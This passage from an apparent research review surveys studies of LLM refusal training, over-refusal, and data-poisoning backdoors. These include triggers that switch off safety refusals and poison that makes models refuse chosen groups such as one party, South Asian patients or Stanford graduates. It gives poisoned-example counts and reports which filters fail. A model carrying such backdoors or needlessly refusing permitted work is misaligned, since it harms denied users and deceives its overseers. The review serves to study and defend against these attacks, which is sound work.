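The group also didn't try jailbreak prompts on the repaired models. The nearest evidence is in *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), where refusals were taught to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no chat or safety training. With 256 safety examples, the model complied with 2% of plainly worded harmful requests but with an average of 21% across four jailbreak-style benchmarks. A repaired chat model might do better if it keeps other effects of its original safety training.

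### Teaching refusals for the first time

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how many safety examples a model needs if it was never trained to refuse. They used LoRA to train LLaMA and Falcon base models for up to four passes over 20,000 everyday instructions and 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions paired with safe responses, mostly refusals.

Without safety examples in its training set, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harm scores began to fall with 100 safety examples (0.5% of the training set) and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000 (2.4 to 4.8%). With 500, the average harm score on malicious instructions was 1.22 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.65 for a chat model trained partly on an older safety dataset.

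Adding safety examples did not make the model less useful in general. ChatGPT, acting as judge, chose the model's replies over a reference model's 30% of the time when the training data had no safety examples, 34% with 500 and 33% with 2,000. But the model trained on 2,000 safety examples (9.1% of its data) needlessly refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such prompts.

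The 500-fold difference between these counts doesn't measure how much harder it is to install refusals than to restore them, because Bianchi's safety examples were mixed with 20,000 helpful ones, while the single repair example was the entire training set. A fairer comparison would train a base model on that one example and test it on both harmful and harmless requests, which none of these studies did. Even models without safety training have information about harm in their activations, but one example can't show them which requests to refuse and which to answer, so the result isn't obvious.

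### Correcting over-refusal with a few prompts

Small training sets can also make an overcautious model more helpful. *Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, ACTOR, for doing this. One test prompt came from someone designing a board game in which players claim to have more fictional children than they do. Llama-2 refused to help on the grounds that this was cheating, but it helped after training.

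ACTOR trains one layer of the model and needs prompts but no written responses. It first computes a refusal direction by the method of Arditi and colleagues. For each training prompt with activation x, it then sets a target:

target = x − α(r̂ · x)r̂ for harmless prompts, and x + α(r̂ · x)r̂ for harmful ones,

where r̂ is that direction scaled to length 1 and α is a small constant. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activation and its target, so training turns the activation towards the target. A harmless prompt that lies far along the refusal direction gets a large correction, and one that barely triggers refusal gets a small one. When the researchers moved every prompt by the same amount instead, the model wrote nonsense.

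Tests of the method used five sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Llama-2-7B originally complied with an average of 61.5% of them. Training with ten such prompts raised this to 89.7%, and training with 100 raised it to 90.7%. In both cases, the model still refused about 99% of truly harmful requests. Gemma 7B's compliance rose much less with 100 prompts, from 71.8% to 77.0%, and its refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 92.5%.

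The figure of ten covers only the harmless prompts that sound harmful. The training set also contained 210 ordinary harmless prompts and a set of harmful ones. Ten harmful-sounding prompts worked almost as well as 100, so the other prompts may account for much of the effect. The method also depends on choosing α well, because larger values quickly made the model less safe.

### The wording of refusals

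Over-refusal also depends on how the training refusals are written. Kim and Kim took 256 of Bianchi's safety examples and split each response into a stock refusal sentence and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. They trained four base models on different versions of these responses, along with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage of requests that Llama 3.1 8B complied with on two benchmarks of harmful requests and two of harmless ones.

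| Training response | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest-Safe (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then explanation | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Refusal sentence at the end | 2 | 4 | 60 | 54 |
| Refusal sentence in 15 wordings, then explanation | 2 | 2 | 55 | 55 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |
| Refusal sentence only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
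| Explanation only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |

Leaving out the refusal sentence nearly doubled compliance on XSTest-Safe. It also slightly increased compliance with malicious requests, but did not make the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The polite opening, a control that contains no refusal, produced almost as much over-refusal as the stock sentence, so part of the problem seems to be that every safety response begins the same way. Varying the wording helped, but less than removing the sentence.

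In another experiment, the researchers added the refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 training responses whose requests contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance for three of the four other words changed slightly or not at all. But compliance for the fourth, "money", fell from 60% to 42% whichever other word the researchers chose. The models had apparently learned to associate a word with refusing.

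The one-example repair may cause over-refusal because its response opens with a stock refusal. The repaired models in Zhang's study complied with fewer harmful requests than the original models, so they may have become more cautious in general. The researchers tested the repaired models on the customer's task, general knowledge and open-ended conversation, but not on harmless requests that sound dangerous. A repair example that explains the problem without the stock sentence might avoid over-refusal, but one such example may not be enough to restore refusals.

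### The advantage of training last

When the damage is light, restoring refusals takes no more training than removing them. Zhang's group restored refusals with ten exposures to training examples, while Qi, Zeng and colleagues used 50 to remove them. Heavier damage may require more preparation. Li and colleagues built their TRACE repair from 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless examples, along with refusals. They alternated between damaging a copy of the model a little further and training a LoRA adapter to restore its refusals. The provider does this once for each base model and then adds the same adapter to every customer's version. With the adapter, at least 94% of replies to harmful requests were safe in every test, and task scores stayed within 1.7 percentage points of those without it. The group left testing against attacks designed to defeat the adapter for future work.

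A company that fine-tunes models for customers and keeps them on its own servers controls the last training step, so it can repair every model without first identifying malicious customers. It would still need to test each repaired model on harmful requests and on harmless requests that resemble them, and repeat the repair whenever the customer trains the model again. Customers with a good reason to want fewer refusals, such as security researchers, would need an exemption.

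Once a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them controls the final round of fine-tuning. Repair can then help users whose fine-tuning accidentally removed the model's refusals, but it can't stop anyone who wants to remove them.

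## Poisoned examples that make a model refuse a chosen subject

Over-refusal is usually an unwanted side effect of safety training, but someone who can add examples to a model's training data can also cause it on purpose. They can limit it to one subject, such as a political party or an ethnic group. The poisoned examples are harmless questions paired with polite refusals, so a filter for harmful text would not flag them.

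### Refusing everything

An early version of the attack did not target a particular subject. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) poisoned 520 to 5,200 examples, or 1 to 10% of a set of 52,000 everyday instructions. In each poisoned example, they kept the instruction but replaced the response with a plausible reason for declining, written by GPT-3.5. They then trained OPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters for three passes through the set. The models had no earlier chat or safety training.

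The models learned to invent excuses for questions they had not seen in training. When asked which US state is the largest, a poisoned model replied that it had no access to real-time information. It also declined to explain in detail how aeroplanes fly, saying that this requires a thorough understanding of aerodynamics. These replies resemble epistemic abstention, but both questions have well-known answers. The middle-sized model learned this behaviour fastest, so vulnerability did not simply rise with size. The paper shows the number of refusals only in a chart, which makes its results hard to compare with later work.

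The poisoned responses were slightly more predictable to a language model than the originals, so a filter for unnatural text would not have caught them. Shu and colleagues also report that the 1.3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score stayed at 25.4% with 10% poison. This is weak evidence that the poison didn't harm the model's abilities, because the score is barely above chance.

Far fewer examples can be enough when they aren't mixed with other data. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service on ten refusals of safe questions, and the model then refused 57% of safe test prompts. With 20 examples that tied refusal to an innocent-looking trigger sentence, it refused 78% of prompts containing the trigger. The same two attacks made GPT-4o, a newer model, refuse only 2% and 13% of prompts, respectively.

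A model's owner will soon notice if it refuses most questions. If it refuses questions about only one subject, people who never ask about that subject will see nothing wrong.

### Matched questions about one subject

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained each model to refuse one kind of question, either about men, about the US Democratic Party, from gamers or from lawyers. The main training set had 10,000 examples: 8,500 everyday instructions, 300 genuine safety examples and 1,200 from the attacker.

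When the target was men or the Democratic Party, the attacker's data included matched pairs of examples. In each pair, a question about the target gets a refusal, and the same question about another gender or party gets a helpful answer. The model therefore can't fit both examples by refusing every question of that type.

The researchers trained LoRA adapters for 100 passes through the data. They tested each model on 100 questions about its target and on the same questions with the target swapped for something else. A program searched the replies for stock refusal phrases, and GPT-4 checked that no useful information followed. Their measure of bias is the demographic parity difference, which here comes to

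difference = (share of target questions refused) − (share of matched questions refused).

Averaged over the four targets, the models refused 88 to 91% of the target questions and 1 to 4% of the others. Their helpfulness and safety scores stayed close to those of unpoisoned models.

It isn't clear how much the matched answers contributed. The paper describes them only for men and the Democratic Party, but models trained to refuse questions about those subjects refused an average of 2.1% of other questions, close to the 2.5% for models trained to refuse questions about gamers or lawyers. The 8,500 everyday instructions may be enough to keep a model answering everything else. The tests also swap the same words as the training data, so they provide little evidence about questions that concern the party without naming it.

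Al Mamun and colleagues also looked for a new refusal direction in a poisoned model. They used the method of Arditi and colleagues, but compared questions about the Democratic Party with questions on other subjects. Questions about the party lay far along the resulting direction. But questions on any two subjects would probably differ in this way, so the direction may represent the party rather than refusal. Repeating the measurement on an unpoisoned model would help show which it represents.

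### From shares to counts

The researchers then reduced the attacker's share of the data and, in some runs, narrowed the subject, for example to the Democratic Party's healthcare policy. The counts and exposures below assume that every run used 10,000 examples and 100 passes, as the main experiment did.

| Target | Model | Share | Count | Exposures | Target questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
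| Broad | Llama2-7B | 12% | 1,200 | 120,000 | 90.5% |
| Broad | Llama2-7B | 2% | 200 | 20,000 | 68% |
| Broad | Llama3.1-8B | 2% | 200 | 20,000 | 72% |
| Narrow | Llama2-7B | 0.2% | 20 | 2,000 | 73% |
| Narrow | Llama3.1-8B | 0.2% | 20 | 2,000 | 76% |

The number of refusals may be lower than the number of poisoned examples, which appears to include the matched answers. The paper also says that 0.1% of the data, or ten examples, can be enough, but the refusal rates it gives for narrow subjects are for 0.2%.

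One hundred passes gave the 20 examples 2,000 exposures in total, more than the 1,560 that 520 examples had in the smallest attack by Shu's group. Repetition can matter a great deal. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) planted examples to make a model label negative texts as positive whenever the texts mentioned James Bond. The attack worked on 21% of such texts after two passes and 93% after ten. A model owner who trained for three passes might therefore get far fewer refusals from the same 20 or 200 examples. Al Mamun and colleagues give no refusal rates for short runs on a single dataset.

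The small share of poisoned examples matters less in the paper's main scenario, where the attacker trains the adapter and publishes it for others to download. That attacker could poison more than 2% of the data, and includes the other 98% to make the adapter useful enough that people want it. A small share is more worrying when the attacker can only contribute to someone else's dataset.

The federated learning experiments come closer to that situation. In federated learning, participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a server, which averages them. With ten participants, each holding 500 examples, one malicious participant made the shared model refuse 59% of target questions and nearly 10% of the others. The attack was weaker and less precise than in the main experiment. It was also long, with 30 rounds of ten passes each.

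### Why narrow subjects need fewer examples

Questions about a broad subject such as the Democratic Party might concern its history, its candidates, its tax plans or how to join it. According to Al Mamun and colleagues, a model keeps answering questions about the target in contexts that the poisoned examples don't cover. An attacker who spreads 200 examples evenly over 40 contexts has only five for each, whereas 20 examples about healthcare policy all cover a single context.

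Deliberate removal of safety refusals spread from one subject to others much more easily, probably because the training only had to weaken a general tendency to refuse. A model has no existing tendency to refuse questions about one party, so it has to learn which questions to refuse while thousands of other examples train it to answer.

The narrow attack used a tenth as many examples, but it achieved less. A model that refuses 73% of questions about a party's healthcare policy may still answer most questions about the party, and the published results don't show how often it does. To block the whole party this way, an attacker might need a separate set of 20 examples for each policy area, or 200 for ten areas. The difference between 73% and 68% is not evidence that narrow attacks work better, since the margin of error on 100 questions is about nine points either way.

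### Effects on patients and job applicants

Al Mamun and colleagues tested how such refusals would affect real applications. Their first test used ChatDoctor, a medical-advice chatbot that asks for a patient's name, gender, age and ethnicity. They trained a poisoned Llama-7B for 50 passes on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. They then asked it 100 medical questions, once from patients described as South Asian and once from patients of other ethnicities. When 1% of the earlier training data was poisoned, the chatbot refused 23% of the questions from South Asian patients and very few of the others.

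The second test was a CV-screening system built on Llama2-13B. The model summarises a CV, then judges from the summary whether the candidate suits the job. The researchers trained it on about 5,000 examples and targeted Stanford graduates. When about 50 of these examples (1%) were poisoned, the system rejected 27% of 100 suitable Stanford graduates. It rejected 2% of the same CVs when they named another university. The paper reports a bias of 27 points, but the difference between these rates is 25.

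The system rejects these candidates because the model refuses to summarise their CVs, so their summaries contain no qualifications to judge. A job applicant sees only a rejection, and the employer may never read the summary, whereas a patient can at least see that the chatbot has refused to help and ask someone else.

In nine other kinds of chat task, including business and education, 1% poison led to refusal rates of up to 40% for the targeted group and under 10% for others. All these attacks work only if the target appears in the prompt, so a developer could reduce the risk by leaving out details that the task doesn't require, such as the name of a university. That is harder in medicine, where ethnicity can affect how a doctor interprets a test result.

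### How much refusal survives clean training

The ChatDoctor model had already been fine-tuned on clean medical data after it was poisoned. In a separate test, the researchers trained a poisoned Llama2-7B on 1,000 harmless examples about cricket. After 150 passes through them, it still refused 26% of questions about the Democratic Party, 27% of those about men, 19% of those about gamers and 20% of those about lawyers. In the main experiment, the same kind of model had refused 88 to 93%.

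Clean training removed most of the refusals but not all, even after 150,000 exposures. The cricket data contained no good answers to questions the model had learned to refuse. Examples that answer such questions would probably work better, but a defender would have to know the target subject to write them.

How well fine-tuning on ordinary examples removes a planted refusal also varies with the attacker's method. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, used five kinds of trigger to train Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse any request that contained a trigger. They then fine-tuned the poisoned models on 100 ordinary examples for three passes. The average refusal rate on prompts with a trigger fell from 84% to 38%, but the final rates for individual triggers ranged from 9% to 70%. Fine-tuning that removes one attack may therefore not remove another.

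### Whether refusal is easier to learn

Al Mamun and colleagues argue that their attack needs little data and leaves few traces because safety training has already taught the model to refuse. The attack only has to shift the model toward refusal in the first few words of its reply, whereas teaching it a new kind of answer would require changing the whole reply.

They support this with a calculation of how far a model's output probabilities have to move. Suppose a model refuses a question with probability p and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability a. The smallest possible change, measured by KL divergence, is

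cost = a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − p)].

Raising the probability of refusal from 1% to 90% requires a KL divergence of 3.8 nats, while raising it from one in a million to 90% requires 12.1. The same formula applies to any other behaviour, with an extra term if the attacker also wants to change the wording within that kind of reply.

The paper concludes that refusal is easier to teach than the other behaviour if the model already refuses at least as often as it shows that behaviour, or if the calculation adds the extra term to that behaviour. The second condition isn't enough on its own, because refusal could still be harder to teach if the model almost never refused a question but often gave the other kind of reply. The calculation also leaves out the difficulty of teaching particular refusal wording. It mainly shows that a behaviour is easier to teach if the model already shows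 it more often, and models rarely refuse harmless questions.

In an independent benchmark test by Li and colleagues, four chat models refused 0.1 to 1.3% of prompts containing a trigger before poisoning, and expressed the attacker's chosen sentiment in response to 1.1 to 2.5%. If only these starting rates mattered, the sentiment should have been slightly easier to teach. Li and colleagues then trained the models on each behaviour for five passes, using 500 instructions from the same collection. After training, the triggers produced refusals in 82 to 90% of cases on average, and the chosen sentiment in 33 to 57%.

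Refusal was therefore easier to teach, as Al Mamun and colleagues predicted, but the starting probabilities don't explain why. A simpler explanation is that the refusals all used the same message. Li and colleagues point out that this creates a very consistent link between trigger and response, and they think this consistency also makes planted refusals easier to remove.

Al Mamun's group made a more direct comparison by training Llama2-7B on 100 prompts with refusals, and separately on the same prompts with responses chosen because the model was unlikely to give them. The refusals produced a lower training loss and smaller changes to the weights. But choosing unlikely responses almost guarantees a higher loss at the start. A fairer control would use an equally short and repetitive response that isn't a refusal, such as a fixed remark about the weather.

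Their main experiment is a better test of whether earlier safety training matters. Llama-7B, Llama-13B and Falcon-7B, base models with no earlier safety training, ended up refusing 88 to 90% of target questions, almost the same as Llama2-7B. They could have learned to refuse from the 300 safety examples in the training set, or from the poison itself. After 100 passes with 1,200 of the attacker's examples, any advantage from earlier safety training may have disappeared, so a comparison with 20 or 200 examples would be more informative.

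GPT-4o is also a problem for the argument that refusal is easy to teach because models can already do it. It could already refuse, yet the ten refusals that made GPT-3.5 decline most safe prompts had almost no effect on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its stronger reasoning protected it, but they did not test this. OpenAI's fine-tuning service may also have trained the two models differently. Refusal does seem easy to teach in many models, but there is only weak evidence that their existing ability to refuse is the reason.

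### A filter no better than chance

To remove poisoned examples before training the final model, Wan and colleagues proposed training briefly on the full dataset, ranking the examples by loss and discarding those with the highest loss. Their poisoned examples had wrong labels, which a model takes longer to learn than correct ones. After two passes through the data, discarding 6.3% of it removed half of the poisoned examples. Retraining on the rest reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 35% and lowered ordinary accuracy by three points.

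Al Mamun and colleagues tried the same filter on 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed only 48 of the poisoned examples, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50. The poisoned share of the dataset therefore rose from 1% to 1.04%.

The researchers suggest that the refusals had a low loss because the model had already learned to refuse. However, they trained Llama-7B, a base model, for six passes before ranking the examples. Wan's group had warned that the filter works badly after that much training because the model has learned the poison by then. In that group's experiment, removing half the poison after six passes meant discarding 53.2% of the data, also no better than chance. The failure may therefore come from the number of passes rather than anything special about refusals. Repeating the test after two passes would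 help settle the question.

Another reason to expect high-loss filtering to struggle with refusals is that they consist largely of stock phrases, which are easy to predict. In the data from Shu's group, the poisoned refusals were more predictable than the original responses, even to a separate model that had not trained on them. A filter that discards hard-to-predict text could therefore keep the refusals and remove unusual but useful answers.

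Whether filtering works can also depend on the subject of the attack. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, planted examples that slanted a model's answers on chosen topics. Filtering reduced a dataset of 52,002 examples to about 9,200. The poisoned share fell from 1% to 0.03% when the attack slanted answers against OpenAI, but rose to 1.14% when it slanted them in favour of Joe Biden. Even in the Biden case, the number of poisoned examples fell from about 520 to 106, so filtering may still have helped if the attack depends more on their number than on their share.

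Detectors that examine an adapter's weights, a model's activations or the updates in federated learning also missed the refusal attack, although they caught other kinds of poisoning.

Reading the refusals may work better than any of these methods. At 2% poison, the training set contains at most 200 planted refusals and about 300 genuine safety examples. A search for common refusal phrases would find most of them, and one person could read all the results. A refusal to explain a party's healthcare policy would stand out among refusals to help with crimes. Al Mamun and colleagues recommend checking refusals by hand, but they warn that this becomes impractical for large datasets and that a determined attacker could get past automated searches.

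Someone who downloads an adapter can't read its training data. They can ask it matched questions about different groups and compare the refusal rates, but they have to guess which subjects to try. An attacker who chooses a narrow subject is therefore harder to catch, and also needs fewer examples.

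## Poisoned examples that switch refusals off

The opposite attack teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, but only when the prompt contains a trigger. Without the trigger the model still refuses, so its owner's safety tests don't reveal the problem. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that success depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Researchers had previously described such attacks by the share an attacker must control.

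### From a share to a count

Wan and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that their James Bond attack needed as few as 100 poisoned examples in models with up to 11 billion parameters. It worked even in 13 tasks that were absent from training. The 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter model. The group was concerned about developers who collect training data from the public, as OpenAI had done with prompts that users typed into its website.

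However, the training set had only about 5,000 examples, so the 100 poisoned examples were also about 2% of the data. Wan's group did not vary the amount of clean data, so its result can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their percentage matters. The attack also changed labels and garbled outputs rather than affecting refusals.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted triggers in the web text that models first learn from, and described most of their attacks as needing to poison 0.1% of that text. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data always rose together.

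Souly's group separated them by giving larger models more text, as developers do. Across 72 training runs, 250 documents were enough to plant the gibberish trigger at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 100 were not. The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model saw 20 tokens of text per parameter:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens in total

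420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, about 22 times their share for the largest model, and the attack worked about equally well on both. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the text, the largest model would require about 155,000 documents of this length.

The older results are consistent with the newer ones when percentages are converted to token counts. Zhang's group found that its gibberish trigger clearly worked at 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or one million tokens, and tested amounts as low as 100,000. The threshold in the newer experiments is within that range, between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens.

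### Dropping refusals on a trigger

Gibberish is easy to measure during early training, but it says little about refusals. For those, Souly's group fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already refused harmful requests. Each training set mixed three kinds of example:

- ordinary instructions with helpful answers;
- harmful requests with refusals;
- harmful requests followed by the trigger, with harmful answers.

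The third kind of example is the poison. The researchers varied the number of poisoned examples and the size of the whole training set, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and ran each combination five times. They trained for a single pass, so the model saw each poisoned example once, and 20 examples gave 20 exposures. In the attack by Al Mamun and colleagues that made models refuse a narrow subject, 20 examples gave about 2,000 exposures.

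The researchers published the results as charts and fitted a formula to them:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. The table shows the attack success rates that this formula gives.

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
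| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

With twenty poisoned examples, the success rate falls only from 61% to 49% as the dataset grows a hundredfold and the poisoned share shrinks from 2% to 0.02%. An attacker would need three or four more examples to make up for that growth. Clean data does reduce the success rate a little when there are few poisoned examples, which is why the paper's title uses "near-constant" rather than "constant".

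Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same points, and this one can't exceed 86%. But one model they examined more closely, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. When the prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger, the model refused 93% of the time.

That model also refused 39% of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 6% before fine-tuning. Most of the increase came from fine-tuning itself, since a model trained on the same amount of unpoisoned data refused 29%. An owner who noticed the change would probably think the model had become too cautious.

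GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although it needed more poisoned examples than Llama. The researchers can't tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains. They give exact counts only for a different trigger, which made the model answer in German. That attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all.

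The design did not test poisoning when ordinary refusals far outnumber poisoned examples. The two were always equal in number, so the extra clean data was almost entirely harmless instructions. A developer's real safety data might contain thousands of refusals. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that case in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They trained models on 20,000 everyday instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals, then poisoned 2% of the refusals. Those 90 examples made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger, even though refusals outnumbered them by 49 to 1.

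### Order, learning rate and separate updates

The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant only if the rest of the training stays the same. When Souly's group trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German with a learning rate one-sixteenth as high, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Using a hundred times as much clean data changed the number far less. Llama also needed more poisoned examples to stop refusing when the learning rate was lower.

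Poison worked best when it was scattered at random through the data, as it probably would be if it came from a contributor. Putting it all at the end worked with 100 examples but not with 20. The more harmless examples Llama had seen beforehand, the more poisoned examples were needed to switch refusals off, and the researchers have no good explanation for this. Poison at the end had little effect if the learning rate shrank towards zero during training, as it often does in practice.

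The evidence is less clear for poisoned examples placed at the start of training. According to the chart captions, they were mostly ineffective, but according to the text, 20 were enough. In both accounts, a long stretch of harmless training afterwards gradually removes the trigger's effect.

The number of poisoned examples matters most, but Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive weight updates containing poison matters too. They base this on experiments with Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose training can be resumed from saved copies, in which they varied the number of poisoned texts per poisoned batch and how often those batches occurred. Spacing out the poisoned batches made little difference, but when each one contained more poisoned texts, the model needed more of them in total.

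This could be because the optimisers used to train most language models rescale each update, so a gradient ten times as strong does not produce a step ten times as long. Ten poisoned examples in one batch would then have less effect than one in each of ten batches. In one test, Pythia learned the German trigger after four batches made up entirely of poison, which is only four updates but about 4,100 poisoned texts, at 1,024 per batch. It made no difference whether the model had already seen 35,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

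If the suspicion is right, adding clean data dilutes the poisoned examples but also spreads them over more updates, which has the opposite effect. The Llama runs used batches of 32, so a set of 1,000 examples gave only about 31 updates, and 50 poisoned examples were spread among them. In a set of 100,000, nearly every poisoned example would be the only one in its update. Nobody has yet tested the idea by holding the number of poisoned updates fixed and varying everything else.

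### Why clean data may not dilute a trigger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned examples. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

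They explain this with a simple regression. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so a model trained on poison alone can't tell which of them goes with the planted behaviour. Clean examples of the same task rule out the first possibility. In their formula, the fraction of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

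where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones and q how closely the clean examples resemble the poison, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger.

With q = 1 and the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 clean examples are added. As clean data grows without limit, the last term vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With enough clean data, the formula therefore gives a nearly fixed number of poisoned examples for a given L, although it was designed for a more unusual kind of poisoning than Souly's. It also doesn't account for an effect seen in the experiments, where very large amounts of clean data weakened the trigger once the average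 batch held less than one poisoned example.

Refusals differ from the German lists in that training on harmful answers alone removes them on every prompt. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that ten such answers are enough to change a model. Ordinary refusals in the same dataset teach the model to comply only when the prompt contains the trigger. An owner's safety data can therefore help hide the attack.

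### Attacks without a trigger

Souly's group tested only attacks with triggers, and there are reasons to doubt that a fixed number of examples would work without one. If the same kind of request gets a refusal in some examples and a harmful answer in others, the model can't fit both, so the balance between them should matter. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed refusals into their harmful examples, the attack became much weaker. When Clarke's group removed the names from its examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings it tried.

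Damage to a model's general quality also seems to depend on the share of its training data that is corrupted. In Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, models trained on partly corrupted text became worse at predicting clean text, roughly in proportion to a power of that share. Still, nobody appears to have run the direct test, which would repeat the Llama experiment with no trigger and a growing number of refusals.

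### How the count varies with the behaviour

Later work supports the idea that the count matters more than the share, but the counts themselves differ widely.

| Work | Planted behaviour | Model | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, planted in early training | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 100 to 250 |
| Souly and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B | About 30 |
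| Souly and colleagues | Answering in German | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Complying with harmful requests | Llama 1B | About 50 |
| Clarke and colleagues | Answering in German, taught through number lists | Qwen3-8B | About 500 |
| *SilentCall* | Making a hidden tool call | Qwen3-4B | 750 to 1,000 |

*SilentCall* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share. So the principle held, but the count was about 25 times the one for Llama's refusals. Part of the difference is that a hidden tool call is a new action the model has to produce exactly, whereas a chat model can already comply with requests. The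 stricter threshold of 90% also accounts for some of it.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found that switching refusals off took a similar number of poisoned examples to Souly's, even when the only response in each was the word "Sure". The training data contained no harmful answers for a search to find. With more than about 50 of these examples, Llama 1B complied with around 80% of harmful requests containing the trigger and fewer than 15% of those without it.

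All of these models are small by current standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same objection to the 250-document result and adds that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than, for instance, stealing data. There is good evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays flat as data grows, up to 13 billion parameters and, for fine-tuning, up to 100,000 examples, but applying this to larger models or datasets is extrapolation.

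### What later training does to the trigger

Developers seldom release a model right after the training stage that an attacker poisoned. In Souly's experiments, later clean training weakened the triggers, sometimes slowly. Llama's trigger for dropping refusals had almost stopped working after 100,000 harmless examples. Pythia's trigger for German faded more and more slowly as clean training went on. Meanwhile, similar phrases soon stopped working, which would make the trigger harder to find by accident.

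Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to switch to German from 90 or 180 poisoned examples, and 100 examples of German questions answered in English were enough to cut the attack's success rate below 30%. The defender needed to know the behaviour but not the trigger. This helps with refusals, because developers can't guess which subject an attacker has taught a model to refuse, but they already train models to refuse harmful requests.

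Ordinary safety training seems to remove this kind of trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the early training text to make models comply with harmful requests. After standard supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the models were not measurably less safe than clean ones, though the gibberish trigger still worked after the same training. Sanderson's group poisoned up to 4% of its refusals, or 180 examples, and a round of DPO on clean data brought the attack's success rate to zero. Clean reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on human preferences, had nearly the same effect.

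Sanderson and colleagues argue that the trigger is dormant rather than gone. In their larger models, poisoning the reward model's data did almost nothing alone but brought the trigger back if the earlier stage had been poisoned too. Their evidence from DPO is weaker. Splitting the poison between the two stages gave 100% success, but putting it all in the DPO data already gave 93%. The comparison is also uneven, because the poisoning rates are percentages of datasets of different sizes.

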